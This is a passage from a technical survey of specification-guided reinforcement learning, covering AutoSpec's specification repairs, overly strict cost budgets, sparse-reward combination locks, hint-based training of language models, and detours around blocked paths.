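The doubt about changed starting positions that affects PastRefine applies less to this gain, because shrinking the safe set can only make the test harder for a given policy. In the published algorithm, though, AvoidRefine always runs with ReachRefine, which may shrink the target of the same edge. If that happened here, easier goal positions could explain part of the gain.

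AvoidRefine responds only to failures that the formula already covers. If a robot gets stuck in the doorway without touching anything forbidden, its run ends inside the safe set, so AvoidRefine does not respond to it.

### What the hull takes with it

Drawing one convex hull around all the failures can rule out a lot of safe ground. Suppose a wall has a narrow door at each end, 10 metres apart, and a wide door in the middle. The agent crashes at both narrow doors, and the recorded states fill a one-metre square at each. Their convex hull is a strip 11 metres long and one metre wide. It covers 11 square metres, although the failures occupy only 2, and it blocks the wide door as well as the narrow ones.

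Closing all three doors counts as a valid refinement because no run satisfies the repaired specification, so none can satisfy it while violating the original. The only safeguard is the success rate that AutoSpec requires of a repaired edge. A separate hull for each cluster of failures would keep the wide door open.

The choice of k also matters. The last of the k states is the crash itself, so with k = 1 the hull may add little to what the formula already forbids. With k = 10 on a 20-step route, the recorded states cover half the journey and may include the place where the detour branches off, or even the robot's starting point. Removing either would block the safe route too.

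It can make sense to remove some states that come before a crash, because the crash may already be unavoidable. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that are safe now from states that stay safe under a given policy. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from a wall, it has not yet broken any rule, but it cannot stop in time.

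No driver could save that car, but a better driver might well get through the narrow door. AvoidRefine cannot tell the two cases apart because it learns only from the failures of the current policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare this kind of error to that of a beginner who runs off a narrow road several times, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and never learns to drive on them. They instead judge each state by how safe it would be if a recovery policy, trained only to avoid accidents, took over. They prove that this allows at least as much exploration as judging the state by the learner's own policy.

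If the narrow door is the only way in, forbidding it makes the task impossible, so the agent has to get better at using it. In a test with 100 rooms and randomly placed doors, Ambadkar and colleagues found such a bottleneck in 80% of the layouts. After reaching a central region, the agent got through to the next one in only 10–15% of runs. AutoSpec raised this to 50–70% by adding a waypoint or tightening the target, which gave the policy an easier goal.

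### Limits that are too tight

A writer who worries about hazards can make the opposite mistake and set too strict a safety limit. Suppose the specification for the two doors allows a collision in at most 10% of runs. The detour is the safer route, but the robot still collides in 26% of the runs in which it takes it. A robot that never moves meets the limit but never reaches GOAL. To reach GOAL as often as the limit allows, the robot must take the detour in 38.5% of runs and stay put in the rest, and it then arrives in 28.5% of all runs. If the writer also requires the robot to reach GOAL in at least 70% of runs, no policy satisfies both requirements.

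Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning uses limits of this form. The agent receives a cost as well as a reward, and its expected total cost must stay within a budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tests whether a budget is achievable from a given state by checking that the lowest future cost any policy can achieve from there is no higher than the budget. For the two doors, this test alone would not expose the problem, since standing still incurs no cost. Exposing it requires finding the lowest cost among policies that also reach GOAL often enough.

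Many methods enforce the budget with a multiplier λ. The learner maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and after each run λ rises if the cost was over budget and falls if it was under. Suppose the budget is 5, the agent keeps incurring a cost of 8, and λ starts at 0 and goes up by 0.01 for each unit of excess. After 1,000 runs λ is 30, so each unit of cost carries a penalty of 30, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If the agent can avoid the cost only by giving up the task, it learns to give up. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some of the tested methods kept their costs down in this way, staying in safe places and not completing the task.

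*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) shows what happens when a designer uses the same number everywhere. Budgets in this field normally depend on the difficulty of the task. The experiment instead applied a budget of 20 to six tasks from a standard benchmark, Safety Gymnasium. The results for two of the four methods on three of the tasks were:

| Task | PPO-Lag: return | PPO-Lag: cost | RLSF: return | RLSF: cost |
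|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 23.50 | 20.70 | 5.78 | 8.20 |
| Push | 1.81 | 19.82 | 0.73 | 14.42 |
| Button | 2.62 | 18.50 | −2.73 | 3.37 |

PPO-Lag, which combines PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, did well on Goal at this cost limit. On Push and Button it stayed within the same limit, but its returns were close to zero, as were those of the other methods. RLSF's cost on Button was far below the limit, and its return was negative. A user who checked only whether the agent respected the limit would have rated these policies as successes.

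A limit can also be achievable and still leave too little room for learning. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, measure the room by ζ, the budget minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. With S states, A actions, H steps per run and a tolerance of ε, the number of training runs in their guarantee grows as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

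- SAH³/ε² if the final policy may exceed the budget by up to ε. This is the same rate as for learning with no limit at all.
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if the final policy may not exceed the budget.

Suppose the lowest possible cost is 4. A budget of 5 gives ζ = 1 and a budget of 4.1 gives ζ = 0.1, so the tighter budget requires a hundred times as many runs. The learner has only estimates of the costs, so it aims slightly below the real budget to be sure of respecting it. This safety margin has to fit inside ζ, so a smaller ζ requires more accurate estimates and therefore more runs. The algorithm for the strict case also takes ζ as an input, which a user facing an unknown environment may not have.

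Experiments with neural networks don't show such a regular pattern. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained simulated hands to play the piano within a limit on actuator power. It tested two constrained methods, CPO and CUP, at limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, training each for five million steps with three random seeds. CPO pressed the right keys less accurately under the two strictest limits, while CUP was least accurate under the loosest. Both finished training above the 4.32 limit on average, but this doesn't show that the limit is impossible to meet, since a longer run or a different method might succeed.

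Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, found a similar split between simulated robots. Two constrained methods met their cost limit on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but failed on the four-legged Ant and Go1, with costs up to 19 times the limit. HASARD's environments are designed so that an agent can always avoid every cost, which means that no limit is impossible to meet. Tomilin and colleagues still measured lower rewards there under tighter limits. Some of that drop is a legitimate result of caution, since reckless play often earns more.

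Sometimes a strict safety limit reduces the return only slightly. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) varied the safety budget of a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, on simulated trains. In one setting, cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0.001 reduced the average number of crashes in training from 124 to 0.3 and the return from 10.2 to 9.4. In another, the agent never crashed, and the return stayed between 9.1 and 9.4 for budgets from 0.1 down to a billionth.

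Designers can start with a strict limit and relax it as the agent improves, instead of choosing a single limit in advance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) found that the pace matters. When the task was to swing up a pole, an agent with too little optimism about untried actions failed to expand its safe region, while one with too much spent its time exploring and collected less reward.

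SafeExplorer takes this approach with walking robots. The agent may move freely within a certain distance of its normal upright pose, and a separate recovery controller takes over when it goes further. The permitted distance grows during training. Daneshmand and colleagues recorded 255 times fewer falls than with ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on Ant and 21 times fewer on Go1, with rewards at least as high. On Ant, their method reached the required performance in all ten training runs, while the five methods they compared it with never did. These results depend on having a recovery controller before training starts. The one used for Ant still failed to prevent a fall in 8.7% of its interventions.

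## Long tasks that are almost never completed by chance

An untrained robot will eventually drive through a narrow door by chance, but it is much less likely to complete a task that requires many correct choices in a row. If the learner receives a reward only for completing the whole task, it has no evidence before its first success that any action is better than another. Researchers call this problem sparse reward.

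### A lock with twenty steps

The standard example is the combination lock. At each of 20 steps, the agent chooses between two actions, one right and one wrong. A wrong action traps it for the rest of the run, and only the 20th right action earns a reward. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this lock to show that, with H steps, such an agent needs at least 2ᴴ runs on average before it sees any reward. Each extra step doubles that number, so a lock with 30 steps takes about a billion runs.

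Adding a waypoint with its own reward after step 10 reduces the total from a million runs to about 2,000. Random play reaches the waypoint about once in 1,024 runs, and gets from there to the end about once in 1,024 runs. With a waypoint after every fifth step, the total falls to 4 × 2⁵ = 128 runs.

This reduction requires the agent to start the second half from the waypoint. It can do so if the simulation can restart there, as the basic version of DiRL assumes, or if the agent has learned to repeat the first half reliably. An agent that reaches the waypoint in 90% of runs needs about 1,140 runs to solve the second half, only slightly more than the 1,024 needed when every run starts there. But an agent that plays the first half at random every time still needs about a million runs, because its chance of completing both halves is 1/1,024 × 1/1,024, or about one in a million.

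Practising on shorter locks also works. *TorsionNet* (2020) considers an agent that learns locks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on up to T, each time starting from what it learned on the previous ones. Even with random exploration, the number of steps needed grows only as AT³, where A is the number of actions. For a lock of length 20 with two actions, this is 16,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

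### What exploration costs

Some learners can open the lock without waypoints or practice locks. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), any learner that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess all H actions at once, so it needs on the order of 2ᴴ runs. A learner that treats untried actions as promising needs a number of runs that is only polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. On the lock, it returns to the furthest position it has reached and tries the untried action there, which takes a few runs per step.

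This strategy depends on recognising positions. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a lock that makes them hard to recognise. Each position on the right path can appear as any of 2ᴴ observations, and each dead end as any of 2²ᴴ. With H = 20 steps, these are about a million and a trillion respectively, so the agent almost never sees the same observation twice and cannot tell whether it is still on the right path. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with H, even if the agent can sample the result of any action in any state. A waypoint would help because its predicate directly tests whether the agent is on the right path.

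Thorough exploration also takes many runs when positions are visible. A learner might explore without any reward so that it can later plan for any task it is given. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that this takes at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² runs. For the building with 900 cells, four moves, 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹². This number grows with the square of the task's length rather than exponentially like 2ᴴ, but it is still far more runs than most projects can carry out.

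Policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which trains the edge policies in AutoSpec, estimate the gradient, which measures how the expected return responds to small changes in the policy, and adjust the policy in the direction of improvement. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studies a chain of H + 2 states with four actions and a reward only at the far end. If the policy chooses the correct action with a probability below 1/4 in every state, and the chain is long enough, the gradient's magnitude is at most (1/3)^(H/4). At H = 1,000, this is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, even though the best policy's discounted return is at least 125 higher than the current policy's.

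The result concerns the exact gradient, so more samples would not help. But it applies only to methods that follow the gradient. Agarwal and colleagues point out that exploration algorithms from around 2002 can solve the same chain with a polynomial number of samples.

*PC-PG* (2020) tests both kinds of method on a harder lock, where random play succeeds with probability 10⁻ᴴ. PPO learned only the two-step lock, while a policy-gradient method with directed exploration succeeded at every length. The reward added to the difficulty of the longer locks by drawing PPO towards dead ends, since each correct step incurred a small penalty and a dead end incurred none.

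### Waypoints from successful runs

AutoSpec's repair for an edge that is too long is AddRefine, which looks for a waypoint in the runs that have already succeeded:

1. Run the current policy many times and keep the runs that complete the edge.
2. Take the state halfway through each of these runs, counting by steps.
3. Compute the convex hull of these states and remove any part outside the edge's safe set.
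4. Make the result a new node, and replace the edge with one edge into the node and one out of it. Both keep the old safe set.

Ambadkar and colleagues tested AddRefine on a task in the nine rooms with a single long edge from START to GOAL. AddRefine split the edge into two legs, and the satisfaction probability rose from 20% to 90%. The success rates of the two legs multiply, so each leg must have succeeded in about 95% of runs. Some of the gain could come from extra training, because the repaired task has two policies instead of one and the published step counts seem to apply to each policy separately.

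A policy that succeeds on 20% of its runs yields about 200 midpoints in 1,000 runs, whereas 1,000 random runs on the lock would almost certainly yield none. AddRefine can therefore improve only a policy that already succeeds sometimes. The same limit appeared when Ambadkar and colleagues combined AutoSpec with LSTS, a learner that spreads its training over all edges at once. On a task with 100 rooms, the success rate on the later edges stayed at 0%, so AutoSpec had no successful runs from which to compute a repair.

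Someone who knows the building can place a waypoint by hand. Finding one automatically is harder if the intermediate steps earn no reward. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that leading subgoal-based methods failed to identify unrewarded subgoals and did no better than general-purpose learners. It also found that making rewards more frequent can lower the success rate, so sparse reward alone is a poor measure of a task's difficulty.

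### When a waypoint makes the task harder

A waypoint halfway through a run may not divide the difficulty evenly. Solving the lock takes 2¹⁸ + 2² runs, or about 262,000, with a waypoint after step 18, compared with about 2,000 with a waypoint after step 10. Similarly, if the only hard part of a journey is a narrow door near the start, the midpoint lies beyond the door, so the first leg is nearly as hard as the whole journey.

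A waypoint off the direct route adds steps. If each leg of the lock took 19 correct steps, the two legs together would need as many runs as the original 20-step lock. With 20 steps per leg, they would need twice as many.

As with AutoSpec's other repairs, the convex hull can include places that no recorded run has visited. If half the successful runs go west of a block of rooms and half go east of it, the hull of their midpoints covers the block. Any pit there becomes part of the waypoint unless the safe set excludes it. A pit included this way causes the same problem as the pit inside MID.

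Even a well-placed waypoint adds a requirement, so it cannot raise the highest achievable probability of satisfying the specification, and may lower it if the region is small and hard to reach. Its only benefit is to make learning easier, so it is of little use on an edge that the learner already handles well.

### Language models and groups of attempts

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning on math and programming problems that software can grade. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, the finished answer is the trajectory, and the grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A long solution resembles the lock, except that the model can sometimes notice an error and go back.

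GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. If one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, and the others get about −0.06. Training then makes the correct answer more likely. *LatentRevise* (2026) describes a common version that also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

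If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, this happens in 98.4% of groups (0.999¹⁶). The model also learns nothing from a group in which every answer is correct.

A success rate of 0.001 is still workable in a large run. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. If every problem had a success rate of 0.001, about half of the steps would include a success. At a rate of one in a million, the first success would take about 1,300 steps on average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for all 156 steps.

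Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, measured how often groups of attempts lack a learning signal in a collection of about 78,000 mathematics problems. gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. It gave both right and wrong answers on only 12.2% of the problems. It failed every attempt on 6.3%, or about 4,900 problems, and solved the remaining 81.5% every time. For this model, most of the wasted attempts were on problems that were too easy.

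Some failures also came from the length limit. On a harder subset, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems with no success from 33.1% to 10.6%. Eight failures are also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that solves it 30% of the time will still fail all eight attempts in about 6% of groups.

### Dropping problems and revealing partial solutions

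The response that takes the least computation is to drop problems that provide no signal. Training on all 78,000 problems improved gpt-oss-120b by an average of 1.1 points across eight mathematics benchmarks, while training on the best filtered subset improved it by 5.8. However, filtering discards the problems that the model most needs to learn.

Another approach is to reveal the beginning of a solution, much like restarting the lock from a waypoint. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) selected problems that a 4-billion-parameter model failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a correct solution from which the model could succeed at least once. They then trained on equal numbers of the original problems and guided versions that included the opening. The table shows success rates on the hard problems without guidance.

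| Training problems | One attempt | At least one of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.57% | 7.42% |
| 256 hard | 13.55% | 32.89% |
| 256 hard, plus guided versions | 15.50% | 42.53% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.81% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy, plus guided versions | 14.32% | 38.93% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy, plus guided versions | 13.98% | 36.42% |

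The first row shows that "zero success" was partly due to chance. After 128 failures, a problem's true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence, and the average over the set was 0.57%. That was enough for ordinary, unguided training on the hard problems to reach 13.55%. The guided versions raised this by only two percentage points, but they raised the chance of success within 16 attempts by almost ten.

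Guidance made more difference when easy problems were present. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of the others. Part of the drop may occur simply because only about a fifth of the problems in the mixture with 1,000 easy ones were hard.

The model must eventually produce the opening itself, just as the agent on the lock must learn to repeat the first half. Qu and colleagues think training with guidance helps it do so because the model often goes back over the guided steps while it reasons, and so practises from states nearer the beginning. When they tested this by telling the model not to repeat or paraphrase the opening, it did better with guidance and worse without it. A model trained to imitate complete solutions solved the hard problems in only 2% of attempts.

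Other projects vary the size and source of the hint. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), an AI teacher decides how much of each solution to reveal to a smaller model. Raising the share from 25% to 45% or 50% led to successes on about 55–60% of the problems on which every attempt had failed. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for training a large commercial model, with hints that shrink as the model improves. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the openings of correct answers that models produced earlier as hints, so it doesn't need human solutions. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints, but only for groups in which every answer is wrong.

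Like a waypoint, a hint can be in the wrong place. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gives an example in which the first half of a solution is mostly routine steps the model can already do. Revealing that half helps little, but a hint for the step where the model gets stuck makes success possible.

### Easier variants

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a puzzle with adjustable difficulty. The model gets a list of connections that form a star, with several branches leading out from a centre, and has to write the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. With ten branches of ten nodes each, a model with 1.5 billion parameters never succeeded.

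Four training methods, including ordinary training and two that reward individual steps, all stayed at zero success. The two step-reward methods estimate a step's value by whether it makes later success more likely, so they had no signal when every continuation failed. A stronger model could supply non-zero step rewards, but the trained model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters. All four methods worked on star graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model began at about 20% success.

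Adding an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five nodes let the model solve the original task with no change to the algorithm. The choice of easier puzzle mattered. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned only to look up a connection. Both times, its training reward levelled off near 0.5 because it solved only the easy half of the mixture. A mixture of all four kinds of puzzle also worked, so a designer doesn't need to know in advance which kind will help.

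This is compatible with the experiments by Qu and colleagues, in which easy problems did harm, because the smaller stars require the same search as the large one, whereas the easy mathematics problems in those experiments could be about anything. In a test with one hard and one easy problem, a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, and an unrelated one slowed it down considerably.

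For mathematics, somebody has to find or write suitable variants. Lu and colleagues took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed on every attempt and showed it one simpler subproblem for each, with a worked solution. Its average success rate on the original problems rose from 0% to 46.9%. They then used such subproblems to build new training problems of intermediate difficulty. Training on these raised the benchmark average by 8.6 points, compared with 5.8 for filtering. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan et al., 2026) instead trains a teacher model to write the easier problems and rewards it when a student model improves on the hard ones.

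### Can training reach solutions the model never sampled?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably, and Sun and colleagues summarise both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that untrained models match or beat trained ones if both get enough attempts at each problem, and concluded that the original model limits what training can achieve. However, a training method called ProRL reportedly led to progress on letter puzzles that the original model handled poorly.

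Sun and colleagues tested this with programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about factories that sort robots. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles so that the model could not have seen solutions before. The 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve its performance.

They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. With this reward, the model began to learn but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. When they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. On this family of puzzles, the trained model did far better than the original model did with 128 attempts, which is strong evidence against a fixed limit.

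The original model may still have been able to write a correct program. A solution with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would probably not appear in 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, but it would appear three or four times on average over 450 training steps of 768 attempts each. Language models normally give every possible answer some probability above zero, so a solution that was never sampled was too rare for the number of attempts.

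A pass-or-fail reward can reinforce only answers that appear during training, which supports the sceptics' view of training with that reward alone. Training first with partial credit, hints or easier problems can make correct answers that were too rare to appear common enough to reinforce. The gains that Qu and colleagues report within 16 attempts do not settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues' claim is about many more attempts.

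New skills also transfer unevenly. Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle somewhat harder problems and new combinations of familiar skills, but still did poorly on problems that required a different kind of strategy. Qu and colleagues expect that giving a model part of a solution will not help when the model lacks the necessary knowledge, because it could not build on that part even if it followed the instructions.

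## Blocked paths

A wall can make one route in a specification useless while the task stays solvable. In the motivating example used by Jothimurugan and colleagues, the agent chooses between corner A and corner B. The specification's graph has an edge from corner B to GOAL, but the building has no direct path between those two rooms.

The edge doesn't require the robot to go straight there. Any route from corner B to GOAL counts if it avoids the obstacle, including one back through the middle of the building. A wall therefore makes an edge impossible only if it cuts off every route inside the edge's safe set. When a learner never completes an edge, there are three possibilities:

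- The specification already contains an alternative. In the example, corner A also leads to GOAL.
- The specification permits a detour but does not name it. On START → MID → GOAL, the robot may go from MID to GOAL through any other room, but the formula mentions none of them.
- No permitted route exists. GOAL may be a sealed room, or its only door may lie inside the forbidden region.

If no permitted route exists, the task is unsolvable and more training will not help. Otherwise, the learner has failed at a task that some policy can complete.

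### Choosing another branch during training

DiRL finds the path through corner A, but it also has to train the blocked edge from corner B to GOAL. If every edge gets the same budget, that edge takes a quarter of the training. In the sixteen-room tests with blocked doors, each segment of the specification offered a similar choice, so the graph could still contain another route when a door was blocked.

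Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, train only the subtasks on the route that currently looks best. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate the lowest subtask success rates that would let some route meet the target for the whole task.
2. Train the subtask that is furthest below its required rate.
3. If a subtask uses up its training budget, treat its measured success rate as a ceiling.
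4. Recalculate the required rates, which may change the route, and continue.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a labyrinth in at least 95% of runs. The shortest route had four subtasks and went through rooms with lava, and touching the lava ended the run. One lava room needed a success rate of 0.97, but the policy for that room had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. Every run on that route had to cross the room, so the route could not reach 0.95 however good the other policies were. The algorithm switched to a route around the lava with five other subtasks and met the target in under two million steps. The first 800,000 steps, at least 40% of the total, went into training on the lava route, which the final policy doesn't use.

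The lava room was open but risky. A sealed room would get a ceiling of zero, and the algorithm would avoid it in the same way. The algorithm keeps every subtask in the model, although Ambadkar and colleagues describe this approach as removing the ones that the agent cannot fulfil. The lava room still has its ceiling of 0.88, so the shorter route would become acceptable again if the user lowered the target to 80%.

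The ceiling is correct only if the policy has stopped improving. A subtask that is slow to learn also gets a ceiling, so the algorithm may abandon a good route. If all budgets run out before any route meets the target, the program reports that the problem is infeasible. This result applies only to the policies it has trained, and the building may still have a route that meets the target. Neary and colleagues suggest lowering the target, training for longer or splitting the task into more subtasks.

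Ambadkar and colleagues saw a similar change of route in their random maps. Each map had ten by ten rooms, and each pair of neighbouring rooms had a 50% chance of a door between them. START and GOAL each covered two by two rooms, in opposite corners. After a central region, the specification offered two branches. In some maps, the agent completed the edge into one branch in under 5% of runs, even after attempted repairs. AutoSpec then took the other branch, where the agent succeeded in over 78% of runs.

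Both branches were in the original specification, so the switch did not require a new edge. Even without AutoSpec, DiRL trains both edges out of a region. The repairs probably helped by making the second branch easier to learn, since Ambadkar and colleagues report that the agent failed on these maps without the repairs. Across five maps, the success rate for the whole task rose from about 20% to 60% according to the main text, or 50% according to the appendix. They do not report how much of the increase came from switching branches.

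A branch with under 5% success may also have had no route. A corner block has four possible doors to the rest of the building, and there is a 1/16 chance that all four are missing. About 12% of random maps would therefore have START or GOAL sealed off, unless the map generator discards them.

### Switching in the middle of a run

Branch selection during training is too late for a robot that meets a blocked path in a new building. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, train one policy on many reach-avoid tasks and then test it on formulas it has not seen. During a run, their program lists the subgoals that would make progress on the formula and uses learned value estimates to choose one. If the agent does not reach it within a time limit, the program marks the subgoal as unsatisfiable and chooses the best of the others. The limit is

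(1 + m) × μ,

where μ is the largest number of steps needed to complete a subgoal at the end of training, and m is a safety margin.

In one test, the agent had to avoid yellow until it reached either a magenta region or a place where blue and green overlapped. Blue and green never overlapped, but both were closer to the agent than magenta, so the agent usually tried to find the overlap first. With the competing methods, the agent then got stuck, but with the new method it stopped looking for the overlap and went to magenta. The failed attempt did not violate the formula, because the agent avoided yellow throughout.

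Waiting for the limit uses up part of the run. If μ is 200 steps and m is 0.5, the limit is 300 steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, three blocked subgoals would leave only 100 steps for one that works.

The program can also abandon a path that is only slow. A new building might need a detour of 350 steps, but the agent would give up after 300 because μ comes from the training layouts. The path might also lead through a gate that opens with a probability of 0.001 at each step, which would still be shut after 300 steps in 74% of runs. As with the jammed doors, the agent cannot tell from a short wait whether a gate opens rarely or never. A larger margin prevents some of these mistakes, but the agent then spends more steps on every blocked subgoal. Once the program has marked a subgoal, it does not try it again at the same stage of the formula.

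If no subgoals are left, the program reports failure. Guo and colleagues point out that this does not prove the formula unsatisfiable, because the agent chooses one subgoal at a time and an early choice can rule out later ones, for example by taking the agent through a one-way door. If the agent can restart in the same environment, it can try the possible sequences of subgoals in turn.

### Detours through a region the specification names

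Switching branches does not help if the good branch is hard to reach from the start. Suppose a specification allows two routes to GOAL, one through MID1 and one through MID2, and training gives these invented results:

| Edge | Success probability |
|---|---|
| START → MID1 | 0.95 |
| MID1 → GOAL | 0 |
| START → MID2 | 0.10 |
| MID2 → GOAL | 0.90 |

The better route succeeds in only 9% of runs. Getting from MID1 to MID2 may be easy, but the graph has no edge between them. OrRefine, the repair that AutoSpec tries last, adds one:

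1. Take the failing edge, MID1 → GOAL, and find the other regions that have an edge to GOAL. Here there is only MID2.
2. Add an edge from MID1 to MID2 with the same safe set as the failing edge.
3. Remove from the safe set of MID2 → GOAL any states that the failing edge does not allow.
4. Train the new route and measure its success rate. If the agent cannot get from MID1 to MID2, look for regions that lead to MID2 and try those.

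If the agent gets from MID1 to MID2 in 90% of runs, the new route succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%.

Ambadkar and colleagues tested OrRefine in the nine rooms on a specification with these two routes. The direct path through MID1 was blocked and had a 0% success rate. Redrawing the regions did not help, but adding MID1 → MID2 gave the agent a working route. The original graph already allowed the agent to go from START to MID2, but this leg was presumably hard to learn, since DiRL would otherwise have taken it without any repair.

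Unlike AddRefine, OrRefine can work even if the agent has never succeeded on the failing edge. It uses a region the writer has already named, so the agent only has to learn to reach it.

The original edge, MID1 → GOAL, could be completed despite its 0% success rate. Both legs of the detour through MID2 stay inside the original edge's safe set, so a run that takes the detour also completes the original edge. This is why the repair is a valid refinement. If the detour works, a policy for the original edge could have taken the same route, given enough time. OrRefine makes that route easier to learn by splitting it at MID2.

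The repair requires training for each edge it adds, and it can also make an existing edge worse. Suppose MID2 → GOAL lets the robot use a ramp that MID1 → GOAL forbids. After the repair, no run through MID2 may use the ramp, even if it came directly from START.

OrRefine also needs a second region that leads to the target. On the chain START → MID → GOAL, only MID leads to GOAL, so OrRefine has nothing to connect. If the agent has never completed MID → GOAL, AddRefine cannot find a waypoint either, and someone has to find the detour and add it by hand.

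### When no permitted route exists

If GOAL is a sealed room, no refinement can help, because a refinement accepts only runs that the original specification also accepts. The alternative is to relax the specification to allow some violations. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes the aim as satisfying the most important parts of a specification when the agent cannot satisfy all of it.

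*Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a robot that has to keep returning to two regions, a and b, when obstacles surround b. An automaton tracks the robot's progress and normally registers a visit to b only when the robot is there. The relaxed automaton can move on without the visit, but the robot then receives a penalty based on how far the run departs from the formula. The reward combines progress through the automaton with this penalty. Cai and colleagues prove that maximising the return prioritises completing the relaxed task, then reducing the penalty.

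A task is called feasible if some policy has a satisfaction probability above zero. A route that works once in a million runs therefore makes a task feasible, but not solvable at any useful threshold.

*Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to a simulated car and a quadrotor. A planner finds a path that violates the formula as little as possible, and the agent learns to follow its waypoints. The agent can learn without a model of how the vehicle responds to its controls, but the planner needs the locations of the obstacles. With those locations, one could often detect a blocked path before training.

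Relaxation also requires someone to decide which violations are acceptable. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) gives the example of a robot that has to buy bread and ice cream at a supermarket. If this is impossible, it can buy the bread at a bakery for a penalty of 5, buy the ice cream at another shop for a penalty of 7, or leave out the ice cream for a penalty of 12. If the supermarket is closed, going to both other shops has a total penalty of 12, while buying only bread has a total penalty of 17.

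In driving, the order of priority matters more. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that a car may be unable to follow every rule because another driver breaks one, the rules are too strict, or they rest on wrong assumptions. The planner then minimises violations in order of priority. If the resulting trajectory is not approved, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

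A learner that can accept a penalty to skip a subtask may skip one that is possible but hard. Suppose it earns 100 for completing the shopping list and can leave out the ice cream for a penalty of 12, which guarantees it 88. If it currently buys the ice cream in only 60% of attempts and earns nothing when it fails, trying earns an average of 60. It will therefore tend to skip the ice cream and get little further practice at buying it, even if more training would have raised its success rate to 95%.

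## Repairing a specification automatically

AutoSpec runs its repairs in a loop around an existing learner such as DiRL. Ambadkar and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The user supplies a SpectRL specification and a threshold p, and the program works as follows:

1. Draw the abstract graph and let the learner train policies for its edges.
2. Pick an edge whose policy succeeds with probability below p, and sample runs of that policy.
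3. Compute a repair from the runs, train a policy on the repaired edge and measure its success rate.
4. If the rate is above p, keep the repair and let the learner train on the new graph. Otherwise, discard it and try the next repair.
5. Go on to the next edge.

If no repair passes, AutoSpec leaves the edge unchanged. It also skips any edge for which the learner has no policy, because it has no runs to work from.

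AutoSpec tries the repairs in a fixed order, starting with the one that changes the graph least:

| Order | Repair | What it changes |
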